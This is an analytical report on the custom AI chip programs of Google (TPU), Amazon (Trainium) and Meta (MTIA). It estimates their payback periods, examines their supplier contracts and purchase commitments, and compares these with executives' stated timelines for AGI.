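The services Google already ran were enough to justify the TPU project, whatever its leaders expected of AGI. Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, after the project had begun.

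### Eight generations

Google announced the eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026, so a new generation has appeared every 19 months on average since 2015. The pace is now about one a year, according to *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密* (郑, 2026). The seventh generation, Ironwood, came out in 2025. Each chip performs up to 4,614 trillion calculations a second, about fifty times as many as the first TPU, and Google can link 9,216 of them into one cluster.

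The eighth generation has two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8t has three times the processing power of Ironwood, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in an interview reported by 张, in *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, that Google expects inference to take half or more of its computing, enough to justify its own chip. Each chip can also do the other's work, less efficiently. If the 8i couldn't train models at all, Vahdat said, Google would have to predict the demand for training and inference over a six-year chip life.

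Alphabet, Google's parent company, has also depreciated its servers over six years. On that schedule, a TPU that Google installs in 2027 should still be working in 2033. Vahdat's caution about predicting the workload suggests that Google does not claim to know what AI will look like by then, and it has designed the chips to be useful for more than one outcome.

TPUs now do most of Google's AI work. A TrendForce analyst told 郑 that Google's shipments of its own chips would grow by 70–80% in 2026 and that these chips would go into about 70% of its AI servers. The analyst also expected Broadcom, which buys packaging from TSMC mainly for TPUs, to take 22% of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced packaging, up from 13% in 2025.

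Customers used to rent TPUs in Google's cloud, but they can now also buy whole TPU systems for their own data centers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, counted more than 100 significant TPU customers in October, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Crux AI will offer the systems too. Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI and has a $16.8 billion contract with it, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Google will receive only a small part of the revenue from selling TPU systems in 2026, and much more in 2027, according to *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (StatementDog, 2026).

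Google's older business, search and related advertising, still brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the cloud division's $30.7 billion, though cloud revenue had doubled in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

### How fast a TPU pays back now

In September 2026, Kurian told investors that Google's AI servers as a whole earn back their cost in less than two years, and that its TPUs take half as long as GPUs (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). Liu concluded that TPU servers must pay back in under a year (2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*). This doesn't follow, because the two-year figure covers TPUs and GPUs together, while Kurian compared TPUs with GPUs alone.

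If w is the share of AI server spending that goes to TPUs, and P is the payback period for all the servers together, then:

TPU payback = P · (1 + w) / 2

If P is two years and w is 0.7, TPUs pay back in 1.7 years and GPUs in 3.4. For TPUs to pay back in less than a year, P would have to be below about 1.2 years. Kurian's phrase "less than two years" allows that, but he would probably have chosen a more flattering one if it were true. The 0.7 is a rough guess, borrowed from TrendForce's estimate of the TPU share of Google's AI servers.

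So a payback period of 1 to 1.7 years, counted from when a server starts work, seems a fair reading. The figure is hard to check because Kurian was speaking to investors and did not explain which costs he included. But he added that most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts comes from five-year customer commitments, which makes the revenue fairly secure as long as the customers stay solvent.

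To meet this demand, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, which was 121% of the cash from its operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. In July its chief financial officer warned that spending would rise again in 2027 (James, 2026, *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time*).

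### The agreements with Broadcom

Google's best-known long commitment to TPUs appears in Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a securities filing dated April 6. Broadcom, which has long helped design the chips, disclosed two contracts with Google. It will develop and supply future generations of TPUs under a Long Term Agreement, and it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031" under a Supply Assurance Agreement.

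It isn't clear whether the 2031 date applies to both contracts. In Broadcom's sentence, it directly follows the rack components, and the TPU agreement has no separate end date or number of generations. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) and Converge Digest's *Broadcom Secures Long-Term Role in Google's TPU Roadmap* (2026) both applied the date to the chips as well, which is a natural reading. The words "up to" also mean the end could come earlier.

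Broadcom disclosed only its own obligations to develop and supply products. It gave no price, volume, minimum purchase or termination terms. It filed the news under "Other Events", a heading companies use for voluntary disclosures, and attached neither contract. Suppliers seldom reserve scarce capacity without getting something in return, so Google may well have promised minimum orders or advance payments, but the filing does not show whether it did.

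The filing is more explicit about Anthropic, which will use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027. Broadcom warned that this depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. It attached no such condition to Google's agreements, perhaps because Google's ability to pay is not in doubt.

Google kept the right to use other suppliers, regardless of what it had promised. According to an analysis by the investment bank Macquarie, cited in TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, conceded in June that the company was losing part of its share of the TPU work. In August, Google signed agreements with Marvell, another chip design company, for inference chips and related parts. *Google enters partnership with Marvell for AI chips* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Google could also acquire Marvell shares worth up to $12.2 billion.

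The Marvell contract gives Google an incentive to buy without obliging it to. Google receives the right to buy up to 58.97 million Marvell shares at $206.58 each. A small part takes effect during the first year, and the rest comes in 240 installments, one for each $500 million of custom products that Marvell sells under the deal, as 郑 explains. Each installment covers about 240,000 shares. If Marvell's share price were $100 above the agreed price, an installment would be worth $24 million, a discount of about 5% on the $500 million. For Google to receive every installment, sales under the deal would have to reach $120 billion by Marvell's 2033 financial year. If Google stops buying, it loses only the remaining discounts.

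A date of 2031 or 2033 in a contract like this is therefore weak evidence of what Google expects. Google gets a place in the queue for chips and, under the public terms, can decide later how many it wants. A company that thought AGI might arrive in 2028 and change everything would still want that option.

### What Alphabet has to buy

Alphabet's own accounts contain much stronger evidence. At the end of June, the company had $707 billion of fixed or guaranteed purchase commitments in contracts with more than a year to run, according to its quarterly report, *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026). Most of this was for long-term agreements that secure future production of data center equipment and components. Alphabet expects to complete these agreements generally by the end of 2030. Rijo reports that total purchase commitments had reached $924.4 billion three months later, more than four and a half years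 of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

Nearly all of these obligations are new. At the end of 2025, Alphabet listed only $7.7 billion in the same part of its accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies*, all of it for content such as video rights. A change in what the company reports might explain some of the rise, but Alphabet seems to have taken on most of these obligations within nine months.

The total should include any minimum purchases that Google promised Broadcom, but Alphabet doesn't name the suppliers, and memory makers probably account for a good part of it too. The accounts show that Google must pay for a very large amount of equipment through 2030, but not how much of that equipment is TPUs.

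### What Google's leaders say about AGI

Hassabis gives the most specific dates. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* he expected AGI in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, though Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his previous forecasts.

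In June 2026, two months after the Broadcom filing, InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) quoted Google DeepMind's CEO as expecting AGI around 2030, give or take a year. A year earlier, Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* that he had talked about AGI helping humanity colonize the galaxy from 2030. His date stayed close to 2030 for a year and then moved forward by one or two years in a few months.

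Hassabis also defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few human experts could pass this test, so Hassabis might expect AI that matches ordinary experts somewhat earlier than his stated date.

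Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, explained on a July results call how the company divides up its TPUs (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). Google built the chip to keep up with voice search, but according to StatementDog's summary of the call, management now puts the development of frontier AGI first, followed by Search, YouTube and Cloud.

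### Whether 2031 is a telling date

The dates for the first TPU and for the chips Google will buy under the April 2026 agreement look like this, with payback estimated from the figures above:

| | First TPU | TPUs under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 2013 | April 2026 |
| First benefit | 2015 | about 2027 |
| Payback | about 2017 | about 2029 for the first servers, 2033 for any installed in 2031 |
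| Hassabis's date for AGI | not yet at Google | about 2029–2031 |

When Google signed with Broadcom, Hassabis's forecast range for AGI ended in the same year as the contract, so the two did not really conflict. The first servers would also pay for themselves by about the start of that range. Only his October forecast puts AGI two or three years before the contract ends, and he made it after Google signed.

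Google's $924 billion in commitments is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's date, because some of the equipment will arrive in 2029 and 2030, when he now expects AGI to exist or be very close. If a TPU server normally pays back its cost in 1.7 years and works for six, then a server installed after AGI arrives still recovers its cost, at a 10% discount rate, as long as it keeps at least 38% of its normal yearly benefit. The fab in the earlier model needed more than 75%. The commitments are therefore consistent with Hassabis's date if Google believes computing power will still earn at least two fifths of what it earns today.

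Google's leaders very likely believe that AGI would make its chips more valuable. They give AGI development first claim on the chips, and Hassabis wants to use AGI for physics research, which would require computers to run it. If AGI needed far fewer chips, Google could lose a lot of money on a fixed purchase commitment, but it could abandon a contract without minimum orders at little cost.

Alphabet could have made these purchases without expecting AGI, though. It has $567.7 billion in signed customer contracts that it has not yet recorded as revenue, equal to 61% of what it has promised to buy. While supplies are short, a cloud company that never expected AGI could sign the same purchase contracts to serve that demand.

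Google has made even longer commitments in its energy contracts, which include obligations through 2054. Many require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. In the first half of 2026 its long-term debt doubled to $101 billion, including sterling bonds that mature as late as 2126. A hundred-year bond would suit a borrower who expected AGI soon, though it may look like a bet on an ordinary century. If Chow and colleagues are right that the approach of transformative AI will raise interest rates, the best time to borrow long-term at a fixed rate is before other people expect it.

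## Amazon's Trainium, sold in advance to customers

Amazon mostly rents out its AI chips through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), whereas Google designed its first AI chip for its own services. Amazon therefore has to persuade customers to choose its chips over Nvidia's. By April 2026, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, Amazon's main AI chip, including on versions that didn't exist yet.

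The program began in 2015, when Amazon bought the chip design company Annapurna Labs. According to Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*, the AI boom was still years away, and Amazon was betting that chips designed for cloud computing would be faster and cheaper than general-purpose hardware. Annapurna's engineers then produced Nitro, which handles networking and security, and in 2018 Graviton, a general-purpose processor that competes with Intel's.

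### From Inferentia to Trainium4

Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, reached customers in December 2019, nearly five years after the purchase. Like Google's first TPU, it only ran finished models. Trainium, which can also train them, followed in October 2022, and Trainium2 in December 2024. Trainium3 began shipping at the start of 2026.

Customers were slow to adopt these chips. In autumn 2025, only a few very large customers were using Trainium at scale, according to VectorShift, which summarizes earnings calls. SemiAnalysis wrote in late 2024 that Amazon was on its way to a competitive chip, and only now considers that Amazon has one. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 does more inference per dollar than Nvidia's GB300. That lead may not last, because on December 1 AWS began renting out Nvidia's next generation, which AWS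 says is two and a half times as fast at inference as the GB300.

AWS expects the first Trainium4 servers in the second half of 2027. Each chip should do ten times as many low-precision calculations as Trainium3 and move data to and from memory five times as fast, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). A year earlier, the targets were six and four times. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to AI agents. AWS had a group of agents run hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel, which cut months of circuit work to less than a week and made an important circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

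The agents improved Trainium4 but apparently didn't bring its release forward. In February 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the chip was coming in 2027, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*, and that is still the plan. Faster design work doesn't shorten manufacturing or testing. Jassy also said that Amazon was already talking to customers about Trainium5, which would arrive in 2029 if it follows Trainium4 by about 18 months.

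### Jassy's letter to shareholders

In his April 2026 letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, so a customer would pay about 23% less for the same work. Trainium3 improves on Trainium2's price-performance by another 30–40%. Together, these figures imply that Trainium3 does 1.7 to 1.8 times as much work per dollar as the GPUs that competed with Trainium2, though Nvidia's newer chips have improved too. The figures are based on the prices customers pay, so they don't measure what a chip costs Amazon.

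Jassy also expects Trainium, at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars in capital spending a year. He expects Amazon's operating margin on inference to be several percentage points higher with Trainium than with other companies' chips. Amazon has not published figures that would confirm either forecast.

The first is at least plausible. Suppose Trainium systems cost Amazon 40% less than Nvidia systems that do the same work. To save $20 billion a year, the least that could count as "tens of billions", Amazon would have to buy $30 billion of Trainium systems instead of $50 billion of Nvidia's. That $30 billion is about a seventh of its 2026 capital spending.

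The margin claim is harder to check. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but AWS sells much more than inference, and severance costs had lowered the earlier figure.

Jassy also explained why Amazon's cash flow would get worse before it improved. AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers. When spending grows much faster than revenue, the newest investments use more cash than the older ones bring in. The data centers last more than 30 years, and the chips, servers and networking equipment last five to six years. Jassy wrote that AWS would monetize much of its 2026 capital spending in 2027 and 2028, that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of it, and that such investments produce attractive cash flow a couple of years after they enter service.

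Amazon (2026) has since reported much faster growth, and several of the April figures are already out of date:

| | Letter, April 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue, annual rate | $142 billion | $184 billion |
| AWS AI revenue, annual rate | over $15 billion | over $25 billion (July) |
| Chip business, annual rate | over $20 billion | over $25 billion (July) |
| Amazon's capital spending in 2026 | about $200 billion | about $220 billion |
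| Trainium4 widely available | in about 18 months | second half of 2027 |
| Selling chips outside AWS | "quite possible" | planned for the end of 2027 |

Part of the apparent growth in Amazon's chip business comes from a change in which chips Jassy counted. In February, he said that Graviton and Trainium were bringing in over $10 billion a year. His April figure of over $20 billion also included Nitro. In remarks to analysts published by Amazon, he said the business had grown by nearly 40% in the first quarter, which would have taken $10 billion only to about $14 billion. Unless the February figure was well above $10 billion, adding Nitro probably accounts for several billion dollars of the increase. Jassy also wrote that the business would have sales of about $50 billion a year if it sold its chips outright, as Nvidia does, instead of renting them out.

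Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, has fallen, as Jassy warned. It dropped from $38 billion to $11 billion in 2025 (The Next Web, *Amazon’s chip business could be worth $50 billion, Jassy says*, 2026) and was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025, and in July it raised its 2026 plan by a tenth (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). This decline in cash flow fits Jassy's explanation, but cash flow would also fall at first if the investments were bad. Results for 2027 and 2028 should show whether they were, because he expects much of the 2026 spending to start bringing in revenue then.

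### Who bears the risk of an early AGI

Without advance orders, Amazon would have to guess how much customers would pay for computing in 2030, and AGI could make that guess far too high or far too low. A customer that signs a binding contract for a fixed amount takes on part of that risk. If better algorithms halved the need for chips, the customer would still owe the full amount, and Amazon would lose money only on the capacity it hadn't sold in advance.

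The two largest known commitments come from AI developers. Anthropic will use up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium generations, and OpenAI will use two gigawatts from 2027. The order book for AWS as a whole rose from $244 billion at the end of 2025 to $578 billion in September 2026, which equals a little over three years of revenue at the current rate. In July, management told analysts that customers had already reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Management also said new contracts would reflect higher component prices, so customers will bear some of the cost risk too.

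How much risk moves to customers depends on how long the contracts last and whether customers can leave them. OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with AWS in November 2025 and later expanded it by more than $100 billion. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, the original agreement would have almost four years left. Schultz describes the Anthropic and OpenAI commitments in gigawatts and gives no exit terms. Anthropic's commitment is for "up to" five gigawatts, which suggests that it could take less, so that figure may overstate what it must pay for.

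Even if a customer can't cancel its contract, Amazon can collect only what the customer is able to pay. Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon had installed only 1.4 million in all by early 2026, according to its results for the previous quarter. Trainium2 therefore depends heavily on a single customer. If a rival built AGI first, or if cheap open models took Anthropic's business, demand for Trainium might fall just when Anthropic could no longer pay for it. Amazon faces the same risk with OpenAI. The contracts protect Amazon well against ordinary swings in demand, when its customers stay solvent, but less well against the upheaval that AGI might cause.

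These large commitments also don't remove the risk that AGI arrives late. OpenAI and Anthropic need their revenue to keep growing very quickly to meet them. If AI progress stalled for five years, the two companies might have to renegotiate, and Amazon would be left with chips it had bought to fill their orders.

### Amazon's stakes in its customers

Amazon has also invested in both companies, which makes their commitments weaker evidence of demand. The newsletter Shopifreaks' *Andy Jassy’s annual shareholder letter covers AI chips, drones, satellites, grocery* (2026) reports investments of $8 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists only $19.3 billion of spending on acquisitions, private investments and similar items over the twelve months to March, so much of the OpenAI money was probably still to come.

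An investor can create the appearance of demand by giving a company money to spend on the investor's own products. That could explain only about a quarter of the $225 billion, even if OpenAI and Anthropic spent the whole $58 billion on renting Trainium. They would have to get the rest from their own customers or other investors.

The investments do make the commitments weaker evidence that customers prefer Trainium to other chips. A developer that needs both capital and computing power may agree to use Amazon's chips as part of a deal, even if it would reject them on technical grounds alone. Anthropic also uses other suppliers' chips, including Google's, so its contract with Amazon doesn't show that it considers Trainium the best available.

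Better evidence comes from customers in which Amazon has no known stake and from short-term prices. Uber is testing Trainium3, and several start-ups have chosen Trainium. According to 鲍奕龙 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Jassy said on the October call that short-term rental prices for older Trainium chips were higher than in the first half of the year, even though Trainium3 was available. Short-term rentals are better evidence of current demand than long contracts because the buyers pay today's prices and can leave soon. But many of these buyers may be renting older Trainium chips only because other chips are scarce.

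Amazon's purchases suggest that it is relying on Nvidia's chips as well as Trainium. AWS plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or 2.25 million a year. At that pace, Nvidia's chips would be about 44% of the accelerators installed over the next two years, and Amazon's own chips would probably be most of the rest.

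More importantly for the question of AGI, the stakes mean Amazon can buy chips with less concern about an early AGI than a cloud company without such stakes. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter (Amazon, 2026) and $53.4 billion of non-operating income, primarily from Anthropic, in the second (Amazon, 2026). These are mostly paper gains, but a company that built AGI would presumably be worth far more. If Anthropic or OpenAI built it first, Amazon could profit from its shares even if its chips lost value.

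### A rough payback

Suppose Amazon has spent $1 billion on each of five AI chip designs, two versions of Inferentia and three of Trainium. That amount per design is at the high end of the range for a large company and probably too much for the early designs. Amazon would recover the whole $5 billion if each of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips saved it about $3,600. If three of them do the work of one Nvidia accelerator, Amazon would need to save about $10,700 per accelerator replaced, close to the figure in the earlier break-even calculation.

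On these assumptions, the AI chip program had paid for itself by about the start of 2026, more than ten years after Amazon bought Annapurna. Amazon needed 280,000 Trainium2 chips to recover that chip's $1 billion cost. If it installed the 1.4 million chips at an even pace from launch, it reached 280,000 within three months. If the Trainium2 project began in 2022, it paid for itself in about three years.

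The data centers and servers cost much more than the designs. AWS's operating profit gives a rough idea of when that money comes back:

- Assume that AWS accounted for $100 billion of Amazon's $128 billion of capital spending in 2025.
- AWS's quarterly operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in the year to September 2026, which is an extra $25.6 billion a year. Assume that the 2025 spending produced all of it.
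- Depreciation reduces reported profit but isn't a cash payment in that year, so it has to be added back. If two thirds of the money bought equipment that lasts five and a half years and the rest bought buildings that last thirty, this adds about $13 billion a year.

The $100 billion then brings in about $39 billion a year, so Amazon recovers it in 2.6 years. With an average delay of one year before billing starts, payback comes about three and a half years after Amazon spends the money. Payback would take a little over four years if AWS bore all of the $1.8 billion in severance costs that Amazon recorded in the third quarter of 2025. It could take even longer, since older data centers and Amazon's non-AI services also contributed to the profit growth.

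Capacity that Amazon paid for in 2026 should therefore earn back its cost around 2030. Google's TPUs seem to earn back theirs sooner, 1 to 1.7 years after a server starts work, but that figure covers only the servers. Amazon's also includes land and buildings, which outlast several generations of chips.

Applied to these figures, the model used for the fab gives m, the share of its normal yearly benefit that the capacity must keep after AGI for Amazon to break even. With a discount rate of 10% and no value for the buildings after five and a half years, m is about 0.5 if the median date for AGI is two years away and about 0.1 if it is five years away. A company can therefore expect AGI fairly early and still build data centers at this rate.

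Advance commitments make the requirement easier to meet. If customers have committed to a share q of the capacity and still pay a share h of what they owe after AGI, and the uncommitted capacity keeps a share u of its value, then:

m = q · h + (1 − q) · u

If customers have committed to 70% of the capacity and keep paying three quarters of what they owe, m is 0.53 even when the rest of the capacity earns nothing. That is just enough for Amazon to break even if AGI is two years away. The value of the chips to Amazon after AGI therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI and Anthropic pay what they owe.

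### What Jassy expects

Jassy gives no date for AGI in the AI part of his letter, so Amazon's spending can't contradict one. The closest he comes is saying that the transition to electricity took 40 years and that AI seems to be moving ten times faster. Taken literally, that means four years, but he doesn't say when those years began or what happens when they end.

Jassy's business forecasts suggest he is planning for a bigger cloud industry rather than a different kind of economy. He told analysts in October that AWS could become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. From today's $184 billion, that requires growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he also expects six to eight AI models to be good enough for at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, and companies to spend the next 10 to 20 years moving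 the rest of their computing to the cloud. He could hold all of these views and still expect AGI in 2029 if he thought companies would run it on rented computers.

Amazon's detailed plans cover a shorter period. Jassy said the company had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters, until late 2028 or early 2029, and could see demand from its largest deals into 2029. By then, Amazon should have recovered much of what it spent in 2026. It can reassess demand, its customers' finances and how close AGI seems to be for each new round of spending.

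Amazon's longest commitments are for buildings and power. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* table for the end of 2025, which covers purchases, leases and other obligations, totaled $439.7 billion, with more than half due after 2030. Some of its electricity contracts run for 20 years. In March 2026, the contracts that Amazon has to value as derivatives had about 15 years left on average, and most of the power was due more than nine years later. Amazon has therefore agreed to buy electricity for the late 2030s, but it can generally cancel its energy contracts by paying a fixed penalty, such as the cost of the power plant that the supplier built for it.

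## Meta's MTIA, built for recommendations and then for generative AI

Meta earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). It designed the first Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) in 2020 to help choose the posts and ads people see. That purpose was as ordinary as the voice search that led to Google's TPU. Meta has since turned the program toward generative AI. During that shift, it has reportedly dropped one chip and canceled the planned rollout of another.

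### Choosing posts and ads

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software has to pick a few items from millions of candidates. *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in this process. A simple model cuts the list to between 10,000 and 100,000, a second model cuts it to a few hundred, and a third ranks them. The third model can do 2 billion calculations per candidate, while the first does at most 10 million.

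About 90% of a typical recommendation model is tables with a row of numbers for each post, ad or other item. To score an ad, the software looks up the rows it needs and combines them in a fairly small neural network. A chip running a basic large language model has to read all the model's weights for each token (a word or part of one) it produces, so it needs memory that can deliver a huge amount of data very quickly.

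Meta's second chip, MTIA 2i, is too slow for this. When Coburn and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B, a small language model with 7 billion weights, it missed Meta's limit of 60 milliseconds per token. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the chip's main memory supplies about 205 gigabytes a second, so just reading them once takes 68 milliseconds.

### What the second chip saved

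The first chip, which Meta presented in the 2023 paper *MTIA: First Generation Silicon Targeting Meta's Recommendation Systems*, was an experiment. Meta wanted its own design because GPUs were not always the best choice for its recommendation models, as its *MTIA v1* (2023) explains. Paul and Nellis reported for Reuters in May 2023 that Meta didn't plan to deploy the chip widely and was already working on a successor. MTIA 2i was handling live traffic by 2024, four years after Meta designed the first chip.

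MTIA 2i has three times the performance of its predecessor on a chip only 13% larger. To save money and power, its designers combined a large, very fast memory on the chip itself with the cheaper type of memory found in phones, rather than using the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that most AI chips use. This works because recommendation models reuse much of their data, so the chip can usually find what it needs in the fast memory. A server with 24 of these chips does about as much work as one with eight GPUs.

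Coburn and colleagues report that the models Meta had moved to the chip had a 44% lower total cost of ownership than on GPUs. Across nine models, the chip did 1.33 to 2.1 times as much work per dollar as GPUs, which corresponds to savings of 25% to 52%. The unweighted average is about 39%, so the 44% may give more weight to the models Meta uses most. Work per watt was about the same as on GPUs, so Meta saved on equipment rather than electricity. Meta's own engineers made the comparison, but they tested the chip on live traffic and checked that advertising revenue did not fall.

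The savings took time to appear. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models at first did half as much work per dollar on MTIA 2i as on GPUs. After eight months of changes to the model and the software, it did 1.8 times as much per dollar as on GPUs. During that time, the engineers rejected a proposed improvement to the model because it would have exceeded the chip's fast memory and cut the model's speed by 90%. They got a similar improvement by adding two layers that fit in that memory.

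Some problems appeared only in Meta's data centers. Meta found memory errors in 24% of an initial 1,700 servers and had to turn on error correction, which slowed the chips by 10–15%. The 44% saving already accounts for this slowdown. Meta also found a design flaw that could disconnect a chip from its server under heavy load, and fixed it with a software update instead of a new chip.

By March 2026, Meta had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. If 300,000 of them replaced 100,000 GPUs and saved $10,000 for each GPU replaced, as in the earlier break-even calculation, Meta had saved $1 billion. That would cover the cost of designing MTIA 2i, and perhaps MTIA 1 as well. All of the savings came from work Meta was already doing.

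### A new chip every six months

Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (March 2026) set out plans for four more chips and renamed the first two as MTIA 100 and MTIA 200.

| Chip | Main purpose | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendations | Lab tests finished |
| MTIA 450 | Running generative AI models | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
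| MTIA 500 | Running generative AI models at lower cost | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

Meta says it can now release a chip roughly every six months, although a design still takes about two years to reach production. Because AI models change over that time, Meta updates its chips often "rather than placing a bet and waiting for a long period of time".

Meta builds each chip from chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon that engineers can replace separately. The last three chips in the table also use the same racks and network. Meta can therefore add memory or change how the chip calculates without redesigning everything else. Memory speed will rise 4.5-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500.

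MTIA 300 shows how specialized the earlier designs were. When hundreds of chips train a recommendation model, they spend much of their time exchanging data. On a GPU, this exchange can slow the calculations by more than 20%, according to Meta (2026), because both use the same circuits. MTIA 300 has separate circuits for the exchange, which reduce the slowdown to less than 0.5%. For a 150-billion-parameter model on 40 chips, the exchange took about a quarter as long as on a comparable GPU cluster, though Meta doesn't say how much this shortened training overall.

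The newer chips will probably cut costs by a smaller percentage than MTIA 2i did, because generative AI needs the expensive memory that MTIA 2i avoided. On its first-quarter call, Meta (2026) attributed most of an increase in its 2026 spending forecast to component costs, particularly memory.

In April, Meta (2026) announced that Broadcom would help develop several more generations of MTIA. The agreement includes a commitment of more than one gigawatt, which Meta calls the first phase of a multi-gigawatt rollout. Reuters' *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* (2026) reports that the agreement runs until 2029. The bank Mizuho estimated that each gigawatt would bring Broadcom about $25 billion, according to Rallies' *Meta Platforms Extends MTIA Chip Partnership Through 2029 Multi-Gigawatt Buildouts*.

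Meta seems to be keeping to its schedule. In July, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Meta would start making an MTIA chip in September and roughly double its computing capacity. The chip, code-named Iris, had passed its tests in about six weeks, according to *Meta’s chip move is real, not theater* (Moveable Feed, 2026). By mid-September, Meta was testing another chip, Arke, and planned to deploy it and a third, Astrid, in 2027, according to *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026). Meta wants 14 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, so the first gigawatt from Broadcom would be only about 7% of the total.

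### Dropping a chip

In February, just weeks before the March roadmap, The Information reported that Meta had scrapped Olympus, its most advanced training chip, because of design problems and was turning to a simpler one (Çıtak, 2026, *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*). Rallies' *Meta scraps second-generation Olympus AI accelerator, boosts Nvidia and AMD supply deals* wrongly declared Meta's custom chip program over. Broadcom's Hock Tan soon told investors that the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well" and that Broadcom was already shipping chips, Sherwood News reported.

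Meta has not said how much it lost on Olympus. Even if the whole project cost $1 billion, that would be less than 1% of the $130 billion to $145 billion in capital spending Meta now plans for 2026. The loss would be less than the project's full cost if Meta stopped before paying for manufacturing or reused parts of the design.

Meta can also buy training chips elsewhere. It has agreed to take six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and millions of Nvidia units, according to devtake's *Meta just committed 1 gigawatt of custom AI chips with Broadcom*. Rallies reports that Meta also plans to use Google's TPUs. The AMD order alone is several times the size of the first MTIA commitment to Broadcom.

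An earlier change of plan was probably much more expensive. Meta had planned to train its models on ordinary processors and run them on its own chip, but this left it behind in AI, according to the trade publication DCD. When Meta scrapped the chip's rollout and switched to GPUs, it had to cancel several building projects and redesign its data centers for liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity.

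Meta has since made it easier to abandon a chip. It uses the same basic server design for MTIA 2i and GPUs, and its software can run a model on either and move users' requests between them. If a later chip fails, Meta can buy more GPUs without changing its products, provided it can get them and has enough power and cooling.

### Zuckerberg on superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, usually speaks of superintelligence, which generally means AI well beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI. His slogan is "personal superintelligence", meaning superintelligence that each person can direct toward their own goals.

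On an October 2025 call (Meta, 2025), Zuckerberg said that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in "5, 7 years, or longer". He didn't choose between these timelines, but said that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he added, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

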